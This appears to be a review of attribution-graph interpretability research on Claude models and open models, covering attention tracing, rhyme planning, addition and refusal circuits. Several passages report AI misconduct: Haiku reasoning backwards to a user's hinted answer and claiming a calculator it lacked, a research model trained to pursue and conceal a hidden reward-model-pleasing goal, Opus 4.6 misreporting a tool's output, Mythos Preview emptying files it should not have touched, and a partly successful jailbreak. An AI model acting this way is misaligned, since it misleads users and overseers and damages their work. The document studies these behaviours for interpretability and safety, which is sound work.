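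In principle, virtual weights offer a more general picture, because the part that passes only through the residual stream is the same for every prompt. In practice, many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × average of (a(s) × a(t)) / average of a(t)

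After this adjustment, many more of the strongest connections made sense. However, the adjustment misses suppression. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight is zero.

### Adding attention to the graph

Four months after the original paper, Anthropic published a partial solution. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's attention by breaking its score into pairs of features. If the residual stream is a sum of features both at the position that is looking (the query side) and at the position it might attend to (the key side), the score is also a sum:

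attention score = sum over all pairs of a(i) × a(j) × (v(i) · W · v(j)) + terms for constants and errors

Feature i is on the query side and feature j on the key side. Each v is a feature's direction, and W is the head's QK matrix. The researchers call these terms QK attributions. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 pairs, so they look at the largest terms first.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each connection in the graph. With transcoders, this is hard to calculate, because two features may be many layers apart and the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance. In a model with 20 heads per layer, features five layers apart would have over 3 million possible chains with one head in each layer. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing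 connections only between neighbouring layers. Each connection then involves one layer of attention, and the contributions of its heads add up.

The drawback is that MLP layers are no longer linear in the graph, so its connections may apply only to the exact prompt. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the alternatives they had tried, which added features for the attention layers, accumulated more error and produced graphs dominated by error nodes.

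On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new method recovers both steps of induction. One set of heads copies information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". These heads respond to a first name at the current position and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." earlier. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the feature for aunt and uncle names in these heads' key-side input, Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts.

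This matching is looser than in the two-layer models, where an induction head matches identical tokens. Haiku seems to use both kinds of matching. When the prompt named "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended in "Aunt Mary", one pair of features matched "Mary" with the token after "Mary", and a separate pair matched names of aunts and uncles.

To change the prediction on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers had to alter about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all the other heads constant, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

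For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found heads that tend to attend to options marked by "correct answer" features. They supported this by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option. They could not find out how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other words.

Which attention heads carry the features can matter more than the features themselves. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features on the word "banana" feed into both answers, but different heads carry them, with one set attending when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. The original graphs could not have shown this because they added all heads together.

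QK attributions explain only an attention head's score for one position. Attention weights depend on how the scores of all positions compare, so researchers must check by hand whether a low score at another position was decisive.

A different approach, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), makes attention part of the substitute. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace an attention layer with many small units, only a few of which are active at a time. This addresses the possibility that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads, so that no single head has a clear meaning. They replaced both the attention and the MLP layers of a two-layer transformer and traced an induction circuit through the result, but the model was too weak to show much else.

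OpenMOSS, an interpretability team at Fudan University that includes several of the same researchers, then combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. It introduced them in February 2026, according to the project page for its software package, *Llamascopium*. Anyone can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* explains that the attention units appear as separate nodes. Selecting one lists the individual features and the query–key pairs that contributed most to its attention, so a user can see why it attended from one token to another. Replacing attention as well as the MLP layers adds another source of error, which is why Anthropic chose a different method.

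Researchers can also change the model instead of the substitute. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model attend to fewer tokens. The retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution in a graph. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. But the training changes the weights, so the simpler circuits belong to the retrained model, and researchers would have to show separately that the original uses them.

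## What did attribution graphs show inside Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Attribution graphs showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reaches its next word through intermediate steps that never appear in its text. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first represents Texas. It may also represent the last word of a line of verse before writing the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) reported these findings when Haiku, released the previous October, was Anthropic's lightweight production model.

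The published cases are selected successes. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers present each case as proof that a mechanism operates in a certain context, without claiming to know how common it is. When the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, although testing the findings takes longer.

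The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. They regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence, because their method partly guarantees the effects on other features.

### Two-step recall

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph shows two kinds of route to that answer. In one, Haiku identifies the state and then recalls its capital. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together, these activate features that promote "Austin". In the other, some "Dallas" features connect directly to "Austin" features, which suggests a memorized association.

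Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give words that were not capitals.

A further test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the California features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The substitution also worked with other places, but features for places outside the United States needed stronger activation, perhaps because they fit this mechanism less naturally.

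A memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento", so the swap is strong evidence that the state features can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much those features contribute to the normal answer compared with the direct route from Dallas to Austin.

The graph also includes a late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" just when the model is likely to say it. The researchers often saw such features in late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence, but they are unsure of their exact role.

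This case required a model that has learned the relevant facts and can combine them without writing out the steps. It did not require chat fine-tuning, the further training that makes a model respond as an assistant, because the prompt was an unfinished sentence.

### Planning a rhyme

The researchers asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found important features on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise and look for a rhyme only at the last word, because a language model writes one token at a time.

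To check that the line break mattered, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and activated a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku rewrote the line so it could end naturally in "habit".

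The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, so the injection overrode the rhyme scheme as well as Haiku's original choice of word. Injection shows how strongly these features can affect a line, but the better evidence that Haiku plans on its own is that "rabbit" was already active at the line break and that suppressing it changed the line.

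The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

Line breaks and punctuation held important information in other graphs too. For example, features for harmful requests often fire on the line breaks between a user's message and the reply.

The couplet depended on Haiku's ability to write verse. Like the Dallas sentence, it was plain text, so an equally capable model without chat fine-tuning might plan the same way, but the researchers did not test one.

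### A diagnosis that the prompt never names

In a medical example, the prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Haiku had to name one other symptom to check for. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but it activated some of the features that the word itself activates.

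In the graph, the preeclampsia features receive their largest input from the pregnancy features and their second largest from the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features then activate features for other symptoms of the condition, including the two Haiku suggested. Another group of features represents disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, which could also explain the pain.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its symptoms switched off. Haiku's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The model therefore had a second diagnosis available and used it when the first was suppressed.

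This patient had textbook symptoms, but a graph for a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles was harder to interpret. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. But the features for acute coronary syndrome received little input from the listed symptoms, and the researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions. Across the medical examples, Haiku seemed to use many rules of thumb in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

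The diagnosis drew mainly on Haiku's medical knowledge. The researchers asked the question in chat format, so fine-tuning may have shaped the reply, but they did not isolate its effect.

### Reasoning backwards from a hint

Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. The written steps can differ from the computation inside the model. For example, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described carrying the one, but its graph showed another method. Lindsey and colleagues compared three problems that required written reasoning.

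| Problem | What Haiku wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | It used the square root of 64 | It did compute the square root of 64 |
| Cosine of 23,423 | It claimed to use a calculator, which it did not have | No sign of a real calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423, with the user's own answer supplied | It gave a cosine that led to the user's answer | It worked backwards from the user's answer |

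In the last problem, Haiku had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, the value that would produce 4. The graph shows the "4" from the user's message and the "5" from the next step feeding into features for 4 ÷ 5, which promote the digit 8. Suppressing these features made Haiku less likely to answer 0.8.

The researchers also varied the user's suggested answer, and Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at whichever answer the user suggested. But when they added suggestions to the square root problem, Haiku still found the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

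Anyone with access to the model's text output could have run this last test. It shows that Haiku's answer depended on the hint, but only the graph and the interventions show that Haiku got its answer by dividing the suggested answer by 5.

The evidence for the second problem is weaker. A graph can miss computations, so the researchers could not rule out a hidden calculation or an informed guess. The graph for the third problem also does not show why Haiku attended to the user's answer. The researchers had a good idea of what they would find, whereas someone auditing an unfamiliar model might not.

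Of these cases, this one probably depended most on chat fine-tuning, because it involves explaining an answer to a user and giving weight to what that user suggests.

Lindsey and colleagues also published graphs of how Haiku adds numbers, refuses requests, responds to questions about known and unknown people, and answers the same question in three languages. In another case study, they found that an attempt to get around Haiku's safety training partly worked because the model identified the request as harmful too late to refuse at once.

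### A hidden goal in a purpose-built model

Anthropic's control over training mattered most in a study of a model other than Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had trained this research model to pursue a hidden goal. It was not a product, so the study is not evidence that Anthropic's products have this goal.

The research model's goal was to please reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. A reward model can have biases that lead it to score some kinds of reply higher than they deserve. The research model's training data included fictional material about such biases, some of it attributed to an invented Oxford study. Fine-tuning then trained the model to act on some of the biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to act more often on biases that the material described but fine-tuning had not covered, which suggests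 that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well as a set of habits.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for this model, using only pretraining data and no chats. In ordinary text, one of its features responded almost exclusively to the invented study and the biases it described. The researchers then tested the feature on 100 short questions and statements. It was active on all 100 in chat format, but on only one without that format, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerned poems. Five other features related to the biases were active on between 19% and 100% of the prompts in chat format, and on no more than 3% of those without it.

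The graphs suggest that the chat format activates the bias features, which combine with features for the topic to promote the biased behaviour. To test this, the researchers suppressed the bias features.

| Prompt | Biased behaviour | Directly trained? | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds verses about writing the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Name some top law schools | Mentions calling 911 | No | 42% | 6% |
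| Name some top law schools | Encourages the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Name the best soup ingredient | Recommends chocolate | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The figures for the law school prompt come from samples of 50 replies. In the soup example, the bias features contributed only weakly to "chocolate", while features for herbs and other ingredients promoted it more strongly. Training had apparently created a specific habit of mentioning chocolate with recipes, in addition to the general goal.

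These results are good evidence that the bias features help cause the behaviour, including two habits that nobody had directly trained. But the researchers already knew the goal, and the training data described it in detail, which made the relevant feature easy to recognise. It is unclear whether the method would uncover a subtler goal. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

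### Counting characters to break a line

Seven months later, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) gave a much fuller account of one of Haiku's skills, predicting where a line of text will end. Some texts, such as source code and scanned articles, limit each line to a fixed number of characters. To predict the line break, the model must track how many characters the current line contains, infer the limit from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. It has to learn to do this from tokens, without seeing the page.

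The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it with line limits ranging from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every limit, and by the third line it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

They started with an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its last line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more characters with its space and full stop. According to the graph, the model:

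1. represents the number of characters so far and the width of the previous line;
2. combines these to estimate how many characters are left;
3. combines that estimate with features for "aluminum" and predicts a line break.

The researchers then studied how Haiku does each step for any line width. Ten features represent the character count, and they are active over overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. When the researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a smooth, twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. Each feature covers part of this curve, so the count can be described either as a set of features or as a position on the curve.

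Certain attention heads compare the count with the line width. The researchers found them with the help of QK attributions, the method Kamath and colleagues had introduced that July. The QK circuit of such a head rotates one curve relative to the other, so that the head attends most to the previous line break when

line width − character count ≈ ε

where ε is a small number that differs from head to head. A single head cannot measure the distance precisely. One, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. Several heads with different values of ε can together tell these distances apart.

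In the last step, the next word fits if

characters left − length of the next word ≥ 0

Haiku represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases that need a line break from those that do not. On real text, this boundary achieved an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

To test the account, the researchers removed the six dimensions that represent the character count. This made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt with other values:

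patched activity = original activity − average activity at the true count + average activity at the new count

Making this change in the six dimensions alone was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line.

Many attention heads together produce the count. A head in the first layer makes a rough estimate by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by the average token length, about four characters. It then adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the true count, and 11 heads across the first two layers explain 97%.

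This account is more complete than those of March 2025 because it covers many texts and line widths and explains where the heads attend. The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with patching and probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's activity), but they made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. The graph helped them identify the right ones. The geometric analysis took a lot of researchers' time, and it works best for quantities that have a known order, such as counts. The researchers did not explain how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the limit.

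Gurnee and colleagues point out that even tiny models can break lines, citing earlier research that found this skill in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The skill therefore doesn't require an especially capable model or chat fine-tuning.

### Attribution graphs in a system card

In February 2026, Anthropic used an attribution graph to investigate a problem in a newer production model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model sometimes misreported the output of software tools when that output was wrong or surprising, according to its *System Card* (2026), a document in which Anthropic reports the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model said the tool had returned 491.

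Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model intended to mislead the user. The graph suggested that the cause was instead a conflict between the model's own answer and the tool's. Opus 4.6 had already computed its answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, a feature for numbers ending in 91, from that computation, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's output.

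After the model wrote "491", however, features for deception and false information became active. When the researchers let the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "are you sure?" Anthropic concluded that the model had not intended to deceive when it changed the number, but recognised afterwards that its report was misleading.

The explanation of how the model produced "491" comes from a circuit, while the evidence that the model recognised the discrepancy comes from individual features and other methods. The graph gave a better explanation than the features alone had suggested. But it covers one exchange, and Anthropic reported no intervention to test it, such as suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 91. The evidence for this circuit is therefore weaker than for "Texas" or "rabbit" in Haiku.

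### What models represent and how they compute

Much of Anthropic's other recent work on production models identifies what a model represents without tracing the computation that produced it. For example, the investigation of Opus 4.6 examined an early version that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a feature for Russia became active near the start of the message, before the text gave any direct sign that the user spoke Russian. An activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words, gave similar evidence. These results show that the model had predicted the user's language early, but not which components made the prediction or how it led to a reply in Russian.

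Researchers can also use individual features to monitor a model during training. A group of features related to being tested was active for relevant reasons in about one in 1,000 of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning transcripts. This helped the researchers find training tasks that the model represented as possible tests.

Other studies also tested whether representations affect behaviour. An April 2026 paper found representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its outputs, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's interpretability research. That month, Anthropic applied the same method to early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. Representations of positive emotions grew stronger before the model took destructive actions, such as deleting things it should not have. Artificially strengthening these representations made such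 actions more likely.

The system card for Mythos Preview lists features, emotion and personality vectors, steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activity) and written descriptions of internal activity among its recurring methods, but not attribution graphs. In one training task, Mythos Preview had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt and shame became active as it considered this. Anthropic found that features related to breaking rules encouraged such actions in some contexts and discouraged them in others, and concluded that an active feature does not by itself show what caused the behaviour. Anthropic also warns that the written descriptions can contain invented details.

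In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again reported that the model seemed aware of breaking rules during some reckless or destructive actions, but evidence of awareness does not show what caused the model to act.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and others at Anthropic, July 2026) looked for a whole class of representations that Claude can report and use in reasoning. It introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages the effect of internal activity on later outputs across many contexts to identify concepts that the model is ready to put into words (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

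In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the concept of France is active in the workspace, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the workspace, Claude could still converse normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities, which is causal evidence that these representations matter for reasoning. A circuit for any of these answers would also have to show how the model gets from "France" to, say, "Paris", as the Haiku graph does for "Texas" and "Austin".

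## Which of the Claude findings had already been seen in open models?

Researchers had already found part of the mechanism in open models for most of the behaviours that Anthropic traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including addition, recognising familiar names, refusal, two-step recall and the use of several languages. The Haiku study mostly added the connections between parts that others had found separately. Lindsey and colleagues credit much of this earlier research in their related-work section. Of the Haiku findings, rhyme planning is the most likely to have no precedent in a language model.

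### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku computes the approximate size of the answer and its last digit in parallel. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path uses what is in effect a memorised addition table for single digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature, "_6 + _9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. The two paths then combine to give 95.

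The lookup features are needed because a feature can't go straight from two numbers to their sum. A feature is active when its total input is above zero, and each number contributes to that input separately. If f(x, y) is the input when the numbers are x and y, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would wrongly be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. An intermediate step avoids this.

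Anthropic's researchers tested the two paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the rough path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. The experiment is good evidence that the paths are separate, but it doesn't show exactly how Haiku chooses the last digit. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 98, but it predicts 92 in the second case, not 91.

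The same lookup feature is active in text with no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year, because 1959 was the year before the first volume and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "_9 + _9", the prediction changed to 1998. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" but also feed the multiplication that leads to 27. The researchers did not work out how Haiku detects that a citation or a table requires addition.

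### A bag of heuristics

Five months earlier, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) had described similar rules in individual neurons of four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where the later MLP layers produce the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to account for most of this computation.

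Each of these neurons follows a simple rule, or heuristic. In "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a result with a certain remainder. Many neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a general algorithm and a memorised list of answers.

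The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. This method classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. They defined the rules themselves and acknowledge that the model might divide the work differently.

They also tested the rules by ablation. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Some accuracy remained because the model uses several rules on each problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer, chosen from the rules that applied to each problem, brought accuracy close to zero. Pythia's public checkpoints showed the same dependence on these rules from step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest point at which the model was good at arithmetic, so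 the rules did not replace some other method late in training.

The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the problems it got right, but those neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less.

Haiku's features for the size and last digit of a sum had a clear precedent in the open models. Nikankin and colleagues treated the rules as an unordered collection, and Anthropic's researchers added how they connect, showing that simple rules about the inputs feed lookup features, which feed rules about the sum. The lookup features were only partly new, because some neurons in the open models already responded to combinations of both numbers.

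Later research on open models makes it unlikely that these features are just products of the transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a transcoder and found neurons for the last digit and the tens digit of the sum, which match two kinds of feature Anthropic found. It also found neurons for whether the sum is odd or even. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tested three Llama models on problems written as symbols, text and code. The models' arithmetic neurons mostly followed the same heuristics in all three forms, though less consistently for division.

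### A helix and a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model represents numbers instead of from what its neurons do. Their paper appeared the month before Anthropic's and studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that the residual stream at a number a is close to

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with one cosine and one sine for each T in 2, 5, 10 and 100

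C is a matrix fitted to the model's activity. The first entry grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle that takes T steps to go round, so 6, 36 and 96 share a position on the circle for T = 10. Combining a circle with the steady growth of the first entry gives a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then patched in the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, while patching in the model's real activity raised it by 8.34. The helix has nine dimensions, and patching in only the nine directions along which the activity varies most raised the logit by 6.13. The helix therefore keeps most of the information the model uses for addition. It did worse than those nine directions on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so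 it probably isn't the only way the model represents numbers.

With numbers on circles, a model can add by rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. Other researchers had already proposed this "Clock" algorithm for one-layer transformers trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum. For 36 + 59, the positions are:

| Circle | 36 | 59 | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
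| T = 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| T = 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| T = 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| T = 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The circle for T = 100 would be enough on its own if the model could read it exactly. If its reading is imprecise, the model can use the circles with shorter periods to determine the last digit.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. What remains unexplained is how the MLP layers perform the rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as

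cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

but they could not isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum also had less causal influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two. They accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama-3-8B, divides earlier research into two camps, one favouring algorithms and the other heuristics, but their evidence overlaps. Researchers in both camps studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and found that a few attention heads move information about the numbers, that MLP layers at the last token do most of the computation, and that some neurons have periodic activity. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 can be described as following a heuristic or as marking one position on the circle for T = 10.

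Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, give the best evidence that the accounts can describe the same neurons. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents months in a circle and could find the answer by moving six places around it.

The researchers showed this by patching activity from one task into another. Activity from "6+8=" made the model answer "February" to questions about months, while activity from the question about August made it answer 14 (or sometimes 114) to ordinary sums. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. The neurons fall into separate groups, each computing the sum on a circle with a different period. The model uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours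 and plain addition, much as Haiku reuses its lookup features for citations and tables.

This explains part of the trigonometric account in terms of particular neurons, but it doesn't prove that the circles are the whole mechanism. Feucht and colleagues had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal to steer the model's answers through the circles. Haiku also has important features for sums that start with particular digits, such as 95_, and periodic functions don't describe these features well. These models probably combine periodic representations with some non-periodic rules. Whether that combination counts as an algorithm depends largely on the definition.

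### Why a transcoder can miss a helix

A flaw in the method may explain why the attribution graphs show no helix. In their 2025 review with researchers from other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues concede that transcoders can break up geometric structure, because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry.

Addition shows how this can happen. A cosine and a sine are enough to describe a position on a circle, but at least one of them is non-zero for every number. Because training penalises active features, a transcoder can do better by dividing the circle into arcs and giving each arc its own feature. The position is then recorded by only a few active features at a time. But the list of features doesn't show that the arcs join up or that the model can rotate from one to the next.

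*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes the same mismatch in sparse autoencoders, whose features are single directions even when the structure they represent is curved. It recommends analysing groups of features afterwards, as a workaround until better tools exist. Anthropic's researchers analysed character counts this way in their study of line breaks. For addition, Lindsey and colleagues left open whether the features form a coherent geometric structure. The lack of a helix in Haiku's graphs is therefore not evidence that Haiku has none.

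The lookup features may still be real. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 open transcoders and found that features closely matching a single neuron account for about half of feature activity in late layers. These features tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while other features varied more. A similar comparison for Haiku would show which of its addition features correspond to neurons, but would require Anthropic's weights.

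### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found how open models distinguish names they know from names they don't. They used sparse autoencoders to identify directions that indicate whether the model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions changed whether a chat model refused to answer. They had trained the autoencoders on the base model, so chat fine-tuning had probably reused an existing mechanism.

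Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate these findings and add the circuit around them. When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, features for the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this activation, and Haiku apologises that it has no record of him. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

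Interventions supported most of this circuit. Activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made Haiku name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

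The circuit may also explain why Haiku sometimes invents facts. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku had apparently recognised the name and responded as if it had the answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who helped run the study, Haiku replied that it could not name a paper with confidence.

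Ferrando and colleagues' research on open models went further on one point, finding that the directions disrupt attention heads that normally carry facts about a person or thing to the last token. Anthropic's original graphs could not have shown this because they held attention patterns fixed. The open-model study therefore explains why a model looks up fewer facts when it fails to recognise a name, and Anthropic's explains why it becomes more likely to decline to answer.

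### Refusing harmful requests

Studies of open chat models had shown that refusal depends on identifiable directions in a model's activity. Lindsey and colleagues found a possible source of such a direction in Haiku. The model has many features for specific harmful subjects, which are mostly active in the kind of ordinary text used in pretraining. These feed into more general "harmful request" features, which are mostly active in chats and lead to features for refusing.

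Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learns about separate kinds of harm during pretraining and that fine-tuning then joins them into one general concept. Transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features, which fits this idea. The evidence is indirect, because those transcoders were not trained on the chats in which refusals occur. Following the same features through fine-tuning would test the idea more directly. Lindsey and colleagues also cite an earlier finding consistent with it, by Jain and others, that safety fine-tuning added a transformation specific to unsafe inputs.

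Anthropic's researchers suggest that some directions found in open models may represent harm in general rather than the decision to refuse. They acknowledge that their results may also differ from those of earlier studies because Haiku had stronger safety training than the models tested there. Graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts contained several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals, which supports other researchers' conclusion that refusal involves more than one direction.

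### Two-step recall

More than a year before Anthropic published its Dallas example, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) reported evidence that language models can recall one fact and use it to find another. Their paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To answer, a model must first identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name.

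To test the first step, they checked whether describing Stevie Wonder indirectly made the model recall him more strongly than describing someone else. To test the second, they checked whether recalling him more strongly helped the model use what it knew about his mother. For some kinds of relation, the model took both steps on more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

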